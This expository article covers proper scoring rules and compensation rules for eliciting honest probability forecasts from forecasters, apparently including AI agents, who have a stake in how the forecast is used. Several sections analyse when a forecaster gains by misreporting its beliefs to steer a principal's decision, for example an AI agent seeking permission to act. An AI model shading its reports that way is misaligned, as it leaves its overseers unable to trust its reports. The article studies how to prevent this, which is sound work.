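# Eliciting honest forecasts from a forecaster who cares how the forecast will be used

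## Proper scoring rules and what they assume

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the actual outcome into a payment or other reward. Meteorologists, economists and psychologists have used scoring rules since the middle of the twentieth century, partly to compare forecasters and partly to encourage them to report what they think. To encourage honest reports, a rule has to be proper, meaning that a forecaster expects the highest reward from reporting the probabilities it actually holds. Many rules are proper, but the proof depends on conditions that real forecasters often violate. For example, an analyst may hope to run the project whose prospects she is assessing, and an AI system's forecast of a market may move that market.

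The principal is the person or body that asks for the forecast and acts on it. The forecaster is the human or AI system that supplies it. For a given event, the forecaster has a belief p, the probability it privately gives the event, and makes a report r, the probability it announces. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The principal wants to know p but sees only r and y, so any payment can depend only on those two. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1981) described the problem in a letter about a paper he had published in 1956. In his example, someone pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed, and must choose payments that lead him to disclose his actual probabilities.

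### Propriety

The most obvious payment, the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration for almost any belief she might hold. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the example of a forecaster who thinks tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70%, cloudy with 20% and rainy with 10%. If she reports these probabilities, she earns 0.7 if it is sunny, 0.2 if cloudy and 0.1 if rainy, so her expected payment is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. If she instead declares sunshine certain, she earns 1 with probability 0.7 and nothing otherwise, so her expected payment is 0.7.

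To state the property that this payment lacks, write S(r, y) for the score that a report r earns when the outcome is y, with higher scores better. A forecaster with belief p who reports r expects

p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0).

The rule S is proper if, for every p, no report gives a higher expected score than r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, credit the term "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea to I. J. Good in 1952.

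A rule that is proper but not strictly proper may give the forecaster no reason to report honestly. A flat fee, for example, is proper because the forecaster can't gain by lying, but it pays just as much for a random report. A principal who has a strictly proper rule can multiply every score by the same positive number, or add an amount that depends only on the outcome, without changing which report is best for the forecaster. The principal can therefore make the payments larger or smaller, or add a fee so that the forecaster never owes money.

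### The quadratic and logarithmic scores

The best-known strictly proper rule is the quadratic score, or Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950:

S(r, y) = −k(r − y)².

The constant k sets the size of the payment. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared errors for "happens" and "does not happen", which comes to k = 2.) The expected score is

−k[p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²].

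Multiplying out the bracket gives r² − 2pr + p. Adding and subtracting p² turns this into (r − p)² + p − p², so the expected score is

−k[(r − p)² + p(1 − p)].

The report appears only in the first term, which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. Take k = 100 and a forecaster who believes p = 0.7:

| Report r | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
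| 0.5 | −25 | −25 | −25 |
| 0.7 | −9 | −49 | −21 |
| 0.9 | −1 | −81 | −25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −100 | −30 |

A report of 0.9 scores better than an honest report of 0.7 if the event happens, but the forecaster believes there is a 30% chance that it won't, and the expected loss outweighs the expected gain. Small misreports carry little penalty, however, because the expected penalty grows with the square of the misreport. Reporting 0.71 instead of 0.70 lowers the expected score by one hundredth of a point, while reporting 0.9 lowers it by four points.

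The other term, p(1 − p), measures how unpredictable the event is, regardless of what the forecaster reports. It is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the forecaster is certain. With k = 100, an honest forecast of a fair coin has an expected score of −25. A forecaster who believes 0.95 and dishonestly reports 0.85 expects −5.75. The second forecaster scores better only because its question was easier. Gneiting and Raftery warn that average scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters faced exactly the same set of situations. Atmospheric scientists have tried to correct for difficulty with "skill scores", which measure a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast such as the historical average. But skill scores are in general improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the advantage of misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts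 grows.

For a single event whose probability the forecaster cannot alter, the unpredictability term is constant and does not distort incentives. But if the forecaster can influence which event the principal scores, or can make the event more predictable, it can raise its expected score without becoming more accurate. Several failures of honest reporting result from this.

Good introduced the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who reports r scores log r if the event happens and log(1 − r) if it does not. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected score is p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r). Its slope in r is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p, where the expected score is highest. For p = 0.7, with natural logarithms, the expected score is about −0.61 for a report of 0.7 and about −0.76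 for a report of 0.9. A report of 1 has an expected score of minus infinity, because the forecaster thinks the event may not happen, and the score would then be log 0. No principal can collect an infinite fine, so a principal who pays forecasters by this score has to keep reports away from 0 and 1.

Developers train large language models to minimize cross-entropy loss, which is the negative of the logarithmic score, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. At each position in a text, the loss is smaller the more probability the model gave to the word, or piece of a word, that came next.

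### Convex functions and tangent lines

The quadratic and logarithmic scores belong to an infinite family of proper scoring rules, all of which can be described with the same kind of graph. The horizontal axis shows the belief p, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the expected score. For a fixed report, such as 0.9, the expected score is p · S(0.9, 1) + (1 − p) · S(0.9, 0), which is a straight line in p. With the quadratic score and k = 100, this line rises from −81 at p = 0 to −1 at p = 1. Each report has its own line, so a forecaster choosing a report is choosing a line.

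The forecaster wants the line that is highest at its own belief. If the scoring rule is proper, the highest line at each belief p is the one for the report r = p. The height of that line, G(p), is the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief p. G is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, because it is the maximum of all the lines. Each line touches G at its own report and never rises above it, so it is a tangent.

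The construction also runs backwards. Take any convex curve G, draw its tangent at r, and read off the tangent's height at the two edges of the graph. The height on the right is the payment if the event happens, and the height on the left is the payment if it does not:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r)

Here G′(r) is the slope of the tangent. If the curve has no straight stretches, each tangent touches it at only one point, and the rule is strictly proper. Putting G(p) = −kp(1 − p) into these formulas gives back −k(1 − r)² and −kr², the quadratic score. At a corner, where the curve has no single tangent, any line that touches the curve there without crossing it can be used in place of the tangent.

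The picture also shows how much expected score a forecaster loses by misreporting, which is the vertical gap at the true belief p between the curve and the tangent at the report r. For p = 0.7 and r = 0.9, the curve is at −21 and the tangent at −25, a gap of four points, as in the table. The split derived for the quadratic score therefore holds for every proper rule. Expected score equals the height of the curve at p, which depends on how predictable the event is, minus a gap that depends on how far the report is from p. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, write the same relation in terms of losses and call its two parts entropy and divergence. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) uses a similar drawing to show a forecaster's actual score, which is minus the distance between the curve and the tangent at the edge corresponding to the outcome.

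The result took half a century to reach its general form. McCarthy stated a version for a finite number of outcomes in 1956 but gave no proof, as the economist KC Border notes in *Convexity and incentive design*. The statistician Leonard Savage developed the representation in 1971. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the later steps, from Hendrickson and Buehler's extension to continuous quantities, also in 1971, to Gneiting and Raftery's complete characterisation. A principal can choose G to concentrate the incentive where accuracy matters most, because the more sharply G bends near a probability, the more a small misreport there lowers the forecaster's expected score.

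### Scores as the payoff from a decision

A second result associated with Savage is that a proper score is the payoff to someone who takes the action with the highest expected payoff according to the report.

A fruit grower can spend 30 to protect a crop against a frost that would otherwise destroy 100 worth of fruit. If the grower trusts the reported probability of frost, r, protection is worth buying whenever r is at least 0.3. Suppose the forecaster's score is the grower's own result: −30 if the grower protects the crop, −100 if an unprotected crop freezes, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes the probability of frost is 0.2 expects a score of −20 from reporting 0.2. Reporting 0.5 would lead the grower to buy protection, and the score would be −30. An honest report always leads the grower to the action that is best according to the forecaster's belief, and no other report can lead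 to a better one. This score is therefore proper, and the same argument works for any number of actions. Foster and Hart use it to show that every decision under uncertainty generates a proper scoring rule.

The frost score is not strictly proper, since reports of 0.35 and 0.9 lead to the same purchase and so the same payment. Uncertainty about the grower's costs fixes this. Suppose the price of protection is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100, and the grower learns it only after receiving the report. The grower then protects whenever the price is below 100r. Averaged over the possible prices, the forecaster's score is −50(r − y)² − 50y. The second term depends only on the outcome, and the first is the quadratic score with k = 50. Gneiting and Raftery describe the general result, which the statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989, that a proper score for a yes-or-no event is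 a weighted mixture of such two-action problems. The weights reflect how much each threshold for action matters. The quadratic score weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic score puts far more weight on thresholds close to 0 and 1, which is why it penalizes misplaced certainty heavily.

Conversely, every proper score is the payoff of an optimal decision. The available actions are the possible reports, and the payoff is the score. Because the score is proper, reporting p is optimal for a forecaster whose belief is p.

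McCarthy had reached a related conclusion by considering how to motivate the forecaster's effort. His weatherman could run experiments at his own expense, and the principal wanted him to run exactly those she would have run if she were paying. In his letter, McCarthy proposed "selling the weatherman our business" and combining the sale with a bet on the weather at odds that were fair before anyone ran an experiment. He recognized that the scheme works only if the weatherman can afford the business.

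### The conditions behind the guarantee

The analysis so far compares reports by their average score, as a risk-neutral forecaster would, but most people also dislike uncertainty about what they will be paid. In an example from *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026), an analyst who believes that a project will succeed with probability 0.75 is paid 100[1 − (r − y)²], where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. Reporting 0.75 pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, an average of 81.25 given the analyst's belief. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer that. A principal who knows exactly how risk-averse the analyst is can adjust the payments to restore honesty. Liu and Saona also looked for rules that work for every degree of risk aversion in their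 model, and found almost nothing useful. Leaving aside reports of complete certainty, such a rule can reward the forecaster for naming the likelier outcome, but not for stating how likely it is. Another solution is to pay by lottery, so that a better score raises the chance of winning a fixed prize. Even a cautious forecaster then wants the highest expected score.

Impatience distorts reports about events with no fixed date. A forecaster asked whether a war will break out this year can be paid at once if it does, but has to wait until December if it does not. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) show in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that an impatient forecaster therefore gives too much weight to the early outcome. Let p be the probability that the event happens by the deadline and q the probability that it happens in an early period, and let a payment in that period be worth 1 + d times a later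 one. Under the quadratic score, the forecaster's best report is (p + qd)/(1 + qd). With p = 0.5, q = 0.2 and d = 0.5, it is about 0.55.

They looked for the effect in the records of 202 users of Metaculus, an online forecasting platform that awards reputation points as soon as a question is settled. When users gave an event a 25% chance, it occurred 23.2% of the time if it had a fixed date, and 17.1% of the time if it could occur at any time before a deadline. The difference remained after adjusting for topic and when comparing forecasts by the same person. Impatience could explain this, but so could a tendency to expect events without a fixed date too soon, which calibration data of this kind cannot rule out.

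Contests award a prize for the best score instead of rewarding each forecaster's score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, consider a forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and faces a rival who reports 0.9. If she reports honestly, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 0.2 chance. Reporting something above 0.9 raises her chance of winning to 0.8, because she then wins whenever the event happens. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results described a similar strategy. He modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest that picks its winner deterministically can make honesty strictly best, and proposed awarding the prize by a lottery weighted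 by relative scores. According to *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026), once a contest has enough entrants, every equilibrium in which entrants do not randomise consists entirely of reports of 0 or 1. The winner is then whoever guessed the right combination of outcomes, and the winning entry contains little information about the probabilities.

Proper scoring rules also assume that the principal can test every forecast against an outcome. If she asks what would happen under each of two policies and then adopts one, she can't test the forecast for the other. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives cases in which the forecaster can raise their expected score by misreporting the forecast for the policy that isn't adopted.

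Proper scoring rules also assume that the report does not change the event's probability. The algebra held the probability p constant while the report r varied. That is safe for a weather forecaster, whose forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but not for a newspaper that predicts a run on a bank, since the prediction could help cause one. Oesterheld and colleagues observe that earlier work on scoring rules assumed forecasts had no such influence. In the model of *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), where the forecast shifts the event's probability, no strictly proper rule makes the original probability the best report, except in special cases such as p = 0.5.

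Finally, the forecaster must care only about the score. In the table above, a forecaster who believes 0.7 but reports 0.9 loses four points on average. If reporting 0.9 would persuade the principal to fund the forecaster's own project, and the forecaster values that funding more than four points, the honest report is no longer its best choice.

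## A forecaster with a stake in the decision

Forecasters often care about more than their scores. Their other interests usually interfere with honest reporting when they concern what the principal does with the forecast, but not when they concern only the event being forecast. An economist who owns shares hopes for strong growth, but her forecast doesn't make the economy grow, so she has no reason to shade it. If she wants a larger budget and the finance ministry will set its budget by her forecast, she does have a reason to shade it.

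### A stake in the event

Suppose a forecaster will gain a fixed amount if the event happens, whatever she reports. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, point out that this stake is equivalent to adding a constant to the payment when the event happens, so a proper scoring rule remains proper.

This assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to the forecaster whether or not the event happens. For a risk-averse forecaster it isn't. If a merger will make her rich, an extra dollar means less to her when the merger goes through. Let m₁ be the value to her of an extra dollar if the event happens, and m₀ its value if it does not. When the scoring payments are small, she chooses the report that maximises

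p · m₁ · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · m₀ · S(r, 0).

A risk-neutral forecaster would maximise the same expression if her belief were

p · m₁ / [p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀],

and that is what the risk-averse forecaster reports. If she gives the merger a 50% chance, and an extra dollar is worth twice as much to her if it fails, she reports one third. A low report works as insurance, since it pays more in the case where she is poorer.

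The formula does not include the size of the payments, so making them even smaller does not remove the distortion. Bruno de Finetti had argued that small payments make risk aversion negligible. In *De Finetti's Methods of Elicitation*, Kadane and Winkler (1987) showed that this is true only if the forecaster's other wealth is independent of the event. In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999), they extended the analysis, called this requirement the "no-stakes condition" and showed that payment by lottery depends on it too. A lottery makes a risk-averse forecaster honest if she has no other stake in the event, but the prize, like any other money, may be worth less to her after a successful merger.

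Armantier and Treich tested the prediction on 301 people in Ouagadougou, Burkina Faso. The participants assessed the chances of various rolls of two ten-sided dice, so the experimenters knew the correct probabilities. A quadratic score paid up to 4,000 CFA francs, about $9. Some groups also stood to receive a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. As the theory predicts for risk-averse people, these groups reported significantly lower probabilities than those without a bonus. The sizes of the effects did not always match the theory.

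Armantier and Treich also showed that the report may not depend on the belief at all if the forecaster is free to bet on the event. Suppose she can bet at even odds, is risk-averse, and thinks the event somewhat likelier than not. She bets until another dollar on the event is no longer worthwhile, which happens when p · m₁ equals (1 − p) · m₀. The formula then gives a report of exactly one half. Over a range of beliefs, a change in her belief therefore changes the size of her bet but not her report.

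The rest of this section does not involve risk aversion. A risk-neutral forecaster has no reason to misreport because of any stake in an event that its report doesn't influence, but a stake in the principal's decision can give it one.

### A stake in the decision

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who must choose between holding a ceremony in the town park and renting a banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner, for the chance of rain.

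Suppose in the example that the mayor rents the hall if the reported chance of rain is 0.5 or more, and that the rental is worth b = 4 to the forecaster. She pays him by the quadratic score with k = 400, so misreporting lowers his expected score by 400(r − p)². If he believes the chance of rain is 0.45, an honest report keeps the ceremony in the park. Reporting 0.5 lowers his expected score by 400 × 0.05² = 1 but gains him 4 from the decision, so he exaggerates. If he believes the chance is 0.3, reporting 0.5 would lower his expected score by 16, which is more than the 4 he would gain, so he reports honestly. The table gives his expected score plus any gain from the decision.

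| Belief p | Total if he reports p | Total if he reports 0.5 | Better for him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −84 | −96 | Honesty |
| 0.40 | −96 | −96 | No difference |
| 0.45 | −99 | −96 | Reporting 0.5 |
| 0.60 | −92 | −96 | Honesty |

He never has reason to report more than 0.5 when his belief is lower, because 0.5 is the cheapest report that moves the ceremony. For a threshold t and a belief p below it, the misreport costs k(t − p)² and gains b. He therefore misreports whenever

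t − p < √(b/k).

Here the square root is 0.1, so he reports every belief between 0.4 and 0.5 as 0.5.

The mayor can shrink this zone by raising k, but only slowly. Quadrupling k to 1,600 halves the width to 0.05, and reducing it to 0.01 requires a k of 40,000. No finite k closes the zone, because the cost of the lie falls towards zero as the belief approaches the threshold, while the gain stays at 4. Another proper scoring rule would not close it either. In the picture of a convex curve and its tangents, the cost of reporting t is the gap at p between the curve and the tangent at t, and that gap always shrinks to zero as p approaches t.

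The remaining lies do limited damage, because the mayor is almost indifferent between the venues when the chance of rain is near her threshold. Suppose the hall costs her 50 and rain on an outdoor ceremony would cost her 100. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.45, the park would cost her 45 on average, so an exaggeration that sends her to the hall costs her 5. If his beliefs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, one forecast in ten falls in the zone and the average damage is 0.5 per forecast. Quadrupling k cuts this to about 0.13, because the lies become rarer and less harmful.

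But scores this large are expensive. With k = 400, a forecaster who honestly reports 0.5 expects a score of −100, so the mayor has to add a fee of 100 to ensure that he never expects a loss. On average she then pays him about 33 per forecast. Without a forecast, either venue has an expected cost of 50, and with an honest forecast the average cost is 37.5. The forecast therefore saves her only 12.5, which is less than she pays for it, so she would do better not to ask for one.

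She could instead keep her threshold secret. Boutilier notes that this weakens the incentive to misreport without removing it. Suppose the forecaster thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. In that range, each 0.01 he adds to his report raises the chance of the hall by five percentage points, which is worth 0.2 to him. With k = 400 and a belief of 0.45, he raises his report to 0.475, where adding another 0.01 would lose him as much as it gains. He exaggerates half as much as before. But he now reports a belief of 0.55 as 0.575, whereas he would have reported it honestly if he had known the threshold was 0.5.

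Another option, proposed in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026), is to anticipate the exaggeration and raise the threshold. Suppose the mayor announces that she will rent the hall only if the report is at least 0.6. A forecaster who believes 0.5 would lose 4 by reporting 0.6, which equals his stake, so he is indifferent. If he believes more than 0.5, he reports at least 0.6. If he believes less, he would lose more by exaggerating than his stake is worth, so he tells the truth. The ceremony now goes indoors exactly when his belief is above 0.5, as the mayor wants, and she has paid nothing for his stake. But she still doesn't learn his belief when it lies between 0.5 and 0.6, because he reports all such beliefs as 0.6. This doesn't matter if she uses the forecast only to choose a venue, but it would if others relied on the number, as a clinician relies on a triage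 score. The method also fails if the stake is too large. Once it exceeds 100, a forecaster who believes 0.5 would rather report a probability of 1 than lose the hall, so no threshold is high enough.

### Compensation rules

To get honest reports as well as good decisions, the mayor has to change what she pays. Boutilier calls a payment designed for a forecaster with a stake a compensation rule. Write C(r, y) for the payment after report r and outcome y, and b(r, y) for what the forecaster gains from the decision that the report brings about. In the mayor's case, b(r, y) is 4 if r is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise, rain or shine. In general the gain can depend on the outcome as well as on the decision. The forecaster cares about the sum of the two, the net score:

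N(r, y) = C(r, y) + b(r, y).

A compensation rule is proper if an honest report maximises the expected net score for every belief, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Boutilier's main theorem describes all such rules. A compensation rule is proper exactly when

C(r, y) = S(r, y) − b(r, y)

for some proper scoring rule S, and it is strictly proper exactly when S is strictly proper. In other words, the principal pays an ordinary proper score and subtracts the value to the forecaster of the decision she takes.

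One half of the proof assumes that the payment has this form. Adding the stake then gives the forecaster a total of N(r, y) = S(r, y) − b(r, y) + b(r, y) = S(r, y). Because S is a proper score, an honest report maximises the expected total.

The other half shows that no other payment works. Let C be any payment under which honesty is always best, and consider the net score N.

1. For a fixed report r, the decision is fixed too, so N depends only on the report and the outcome, as any scoring rule does.
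2. Honesty maximises the expected value of N for every belief, so N is itself a proper scoring rule.
3. Subtracting the stake from N gives C, which is therefore a proper score minus the stake.

The payment must therefore have a jump in it. As with any proper rule, an honest forecaster's expected net score G(p) is a convex function of his belief p, so it has no jumps between 0 and 1. His gain from the decision jumps up by 4 when his belief crosses the mayor's threshold, so his expected payment must drop by 4 there. Lovén and Tarkoma prove the same result for an agent seeking approval to act. They conclude that the charge is indispensable and that redesigning the score is neither necessary nor sufficient. Their main application is an AI agent that states its confidence that an action will succeed and values permission to carry it out.

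The mayor can therefore keep the quadratic score and charge the forecaster 4 whenever she rents the hall:

C(r, y) = −k(r − y)² − 4 if r ≥ 0.5, and −k(r − y)² otherwise.

With k = 400 and a belief of 0.45, an honest report gives him an expected total of −99. If he reports 0.5, his expected score is −100, and the 4 he gains from the hall offsets the charge of 4, so his expected total is also −100. Exaggerating now lowers his expected total by 1.

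Once the charge is in place, k no longer has to be large. With k = 4 and no charge, the square root of b/k is 1, so the forecaster would report every belief below 0.5 as 0.5. With the charge, reporting 0.45 as 0.5 costs him only 0.01, but he gains nothing by it, so he still prefers the truth. The mayor can set k just high enough to make careful forecasting worth the forecaster's effort, and avoid the large fees that k = 400 required.

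The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold either. Boutilier observes that she can announce the score S and promise to deduct from it her chosen venue's value to him. He only needs to be able to check, after the event, which venue she chose.

But the mayor has to know how much the hall is worth to the forecaster. If it is worth 4 and she deducts only 3, he behaves like a forecaster with a stake of 1. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) proves that when the principal knows only a limit on such outside interests, no finite budget can rule out manipulation. The theorem behind the deduction also relies on features of the weather that many other events lack. The choice of venue doesn't change the chance of rain, and the mayor finds out whether it rained wherever she holds the ceremony. If a decision could make the event easier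 to predict, the score itself would give the forecaster a stake in that decision.

### Paying the forecaster's loss from honesty

Before stating the general theorem, Boutilier describes a more intuitive rule, which compensates the forecaster for whatever he loses by telling the truth. The principal assumes the report is honest and works out which decision the forecaster would then prefer. After seeing the outcome, she pays him the difference between what that decision would have given him and what he got from the decision she took.

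The weather forecaster always prefers the hall, so under this rule the mayor pays him 4 when she chooses the park and nothing when she chooses the hall. He ends up with 4 either way, so he can't gain by lying. The payment fits the theorem, with the constant 4 as the proper score S.

The rule is less trivial when the forecaster's preference depends on what he believes. In the 2012 version of the paper, Boutilier replaces the mayor with a company's chief strategy officer, who asks the head of a division how likely it is that demand for a new product will be high. The head gains influence if the company develops the product, but loses some if the product then fails. Suppose that if the company develops it, he gains 10 when demand is high and loses 10 when demand is low, and that he gets 0 if the company drops it. He wants development whenever he believes the chance of high demand is above 0.5,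 but the company, which bears the costs, wants it only above 0.7. Assume the company learns the level of demand whether or not it develops the product.

The company and the head disagree only when the head's belief lies between 0.5 and 0.7. For reports in that range, the company drops the product but pays the head 10 if demand turns out to be high and collects 10 from him if it turns out to be low, matching what he would have gained or lost if the product had been developed. For all other reports it pays nothing. If the head believes the probability of high demand is 0.6, he expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 from an honest report. He can't do better by misreporting, since reporting 0.8 would get the product developed, which is also worth 2 to him, and reporting 0.3 would get it dropped without compensation, which is worth 0.

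But other reports can score as well as the honest one, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper. The head's net score is the payoff from his own favourite decision, and that decision is the same for every belief above 0.5. The fruit grower's frost score in the previous section had the same defect. The weather forecaster's case is worse because his favourite decision never changes, so he could report a random number without losing anything. The principal can fix this by adding a small strictly proper score. For example, a bonus of 1 − (r − y)² makes the honest report the only best one, and the mayor pays at most 1 more.

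### Participation and its cost

Propriety ensures that a forecaster who makes a report makes an honest one, but not that he wants to make one. Suppose the mayor pays him no fee and charges him 4 whenever she rents the hall. If he expects rain, he would have to pay to say so. Boutilier therefore considers two further conditions.

A compensation rule satisfies weak participation if an honest forecaster never expects to owe money, whatever he believes. The curve G, which gives his expected net score, must therefore be at least as high as his expected gain from the decision that his report leads to. For the mayor, G must be at least 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and at least 4 for beliefs of 0.5 or more.

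Under one rule that meets this condition, the mayor pays the forecaster 8 if it rains and charges him 4 if she rents the hall. His net score is 8 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, whatever he reports, so he gains nothing by lying. His expected payment is 8p when the ceremony stays in the park and 8p − 4 when it moves, and neither is ever negative. If he believes the chance of rain is 0.1, the mayor pays 0.8 on average for the forecast.

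The forecaster might still prefer to keep quiet. Suppose he believes 0.1 but suspects that, without a forecast, the nervous mayor would rent the hall. Silence would be worth 4 to him and an honest forecast only 0.8. Strong participation rules this out by requiring that an honest forecaster expect at least as much as he would get from any decision the principal might take. In the mayor's case, G must be at least 4 at every belief.

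The rule that pays the loss from honesty satisfies strong participation, and Boutilier notes that no rule satisfying it can pay less. In a dry town, where the belief is 0.1, that rule costs the mayor 4, while the rule that pays for rain, which gives a weaker guarantee, costs her 0.8. In a wet town, where the belief is 0.9, the stronger guarantee is cheaper. The rule that pays the loss from honesty costs her nothing, because she was going to rent the hall anyway, and the rule that pays for rain costs her an expected 3.2.

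Whether compensation is worth paying depends on how large the forecaster's stake is relative to the principal's. If all beliefs are equally likely, the mayor chooses the park half the time, and compensating the forecaster for what he loses by being honest costs her an average of 2 per forecast. The forecast saves her 12.5. If his stake were 25 instead of 4, she would pay 12.5 on average and break even, and with any larger stake she would lose by asking him. Boutilier expects that a forecaster's interest in a decision will usually be much smaller than the decision maker's, and that compensation isn't worthwhile otherwise.

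Strong participation is useful when the mayor doesn't know what the forecaster expects to happen if he stays silent. She can often do better by settling in advance what will happen if he does. If everyone knows that the ceremony stays in the park unless a forecast leads her to move it, he gains nothing by staying silent. She can then charge him the full 4 when she rents the hall, pay him only the small accuracy bonus, and still leave him better off than if he had said nothing. This works only if he can afford the charge and the hall brings him money or something he would give up money for. An employer can more simply make forecasting part of the job and accept that some employees would rather not have been asked.

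### Aligned interests

The division head needed compensation only for beliefs between 0.5 and 0.7, where he and the company wanted different decisions. If the company also wanted to develop the product whenever the chance of high demand was above 0.5, there would be no such beliefs, and the rule that compensates him for what he loses by being honest would never pay anything. The same holds for any forecaster who always wants the decision the principal would make after hearing its honest forecast. The forecaster can care less than the principal does, or for different reasons, so long as both would switch from one decision to the other at the same probability.

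Such a forecaster has no reason to tell a lie that changes the decision, though it may be careless about the exact number. A division head who believes the probability is 0.6 loses nothing by reporting 0.9 if both reports lead to development. A principal who wants the exact number can pay an ordinary quadratic score with no deduction, because an honest report then maximises the forecaster's expected score and brings about the decision it prefers.

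Boutilier advises seeking forecasts from people whose interests align with the principal's, who have only a small stake in the decision, or whom the principal can require to answer. He thinks companies can usually find such people, since employees' incentives are reasonably well aligned with the firm's and outside consultants seldom care much which decision it makes. He gives no data for this, and his own examples suggest that this alignment often fails inside organisations. In one, a division head misstates demand to win research funding for his unit. In another, a member of a hiring committee misreports the odds that a candidate will accept a rival offer, so that the committee makes its offers in the order he prefers. In both cases the person with the stake may also know the most, which is why Boutilier rejects the simplest remedy, ignoring forecasts from anyone with a conflict of interest.

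## When the stake is unknown or cannot be paid for

The deduction keeps a self-interested forecaster honest only if it equals his stake exactly. If the mayor deducts 3 for a hall rental worth 4 to the weather forecaster, he still has a stake of 1, and with k = 400 he reports any belief between 0.45 and 0.5 as 0.5. If she deducts 6, each rental leaves him 2 worse off, and he reports beliefs between 0.5 and about 0.57 as just under 0.5. Deducting 8 would distort his reports as much as deducting nothing. A principal who can put probabilities on the possible stakes could deduct their average, and Boutilier thinks this may work reasonably well in practice. However, it makes honesty optimal only if the average equals the forecaster's actual stake.

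The mayor can't solve the problem by asking the forecaster what the hall is worth to him. She would deduct whatever value he reported, so he would say it is worth nothing. If she used the rule that pays him for losing the hall, he would exaggerate its value. Boutilier mentions preliminary results, obtained with the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm, suggesting that a principal who always takes the decision that looks best to her can't in general get both an honest forecast and an honest report of the stake.

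### How much an error can cost

Principals usually know something about a forecaster's interests. Boutilier supposes that the principal can bound what the forecaster would gain from each decision and outcome within a range no wider than δ. The principal picks a figure from each range and deducts it from the forecaster's payment if that decision and outcome occur. The forecaster can then gain at most 2δ by lying, because the principal's figure may be too low by δ for the decision he wants and too high by δ for the alternative.

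Suppose the mayor knows that the park is worth between 0 and 2 to the forecaster and the hall between 3 and 5, so that δ = 2. If she values the park at 2 and the hall at 3, she estimates the difference as 1. The true difference could be 5, so her error could be as large as 4, which is 2δ. If she uses the midpoint of each range, she estimates the difference as 3. The true difference lies between 1 and 5, so her error is at most 2. Boutilier calls this a uniform estimate, and it limits the gain from lying to δ. The mayor can use points other than the midpoints, as long as she picks the same relative position in every range. The forecaster cares only about differences between decisions, so errors in the same direction partly cancel.

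The size of the lie depends on how quickly the score penalises larger misreports, but Boutilier's definitions contain a slip on this point. He calls the curve G "robust" with factor m if every misreport lowers the expected score by at least m times the distance between the report and the forecaster's belief, which would limit the lie to 2δ/m. No convex curve has this property, because its slope would have to rise by at least 2m between any two points, however close together, and so would rise without limit between 0 and 1. Under the quadratic score with k = 400, for example, misreporting by 0.01 lowers the expected score by 0.04, but misreporting by 0.001 lowers it by only 0.0004. Squaring the distance would repair the definition, but Boutilier's 2012 version keeps it unsquared.

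Both versions also give a bound that does hold, based on the usual notion of strong convexity. If the second derivative of G is at least m everywhere, a misreport costs at least half of m times its squared distance from the belief. The forecaster won't give up more than the 2δ he could gain, so

(m/2)(r − p)² ≤ 2δ, and therefore |r − p| ≤ 2√(δ/m).

With a uniform estimate, the forecaster misreports by at most √(2δ/m). For the quadratic score m is 2k, so with k = 400 and δ = 1 the limit is 0.05 with a uniform estimate and 0.07 without one. To halve these limits, the mayor would have to know the forecaster's interests four times as precisely or make the scores four times as large.

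The principal loses less than the size of the lies might suggest, because the forecaster lies only where a small misreport can change her choice, and there she is almost indifferent between the venues. If no lie exceeds 0.05, she loses at most 5 on any forecast, and at most 0.125 per forecast on average if all beliefs are equally likely. This average shrinks in proportion to δ. Boutilier's general bound on the principal's loss multiplies the largest possible lie by the fastest rate at which the loss from a wrong decision grows, and adjusts for events with many possible outcomes.

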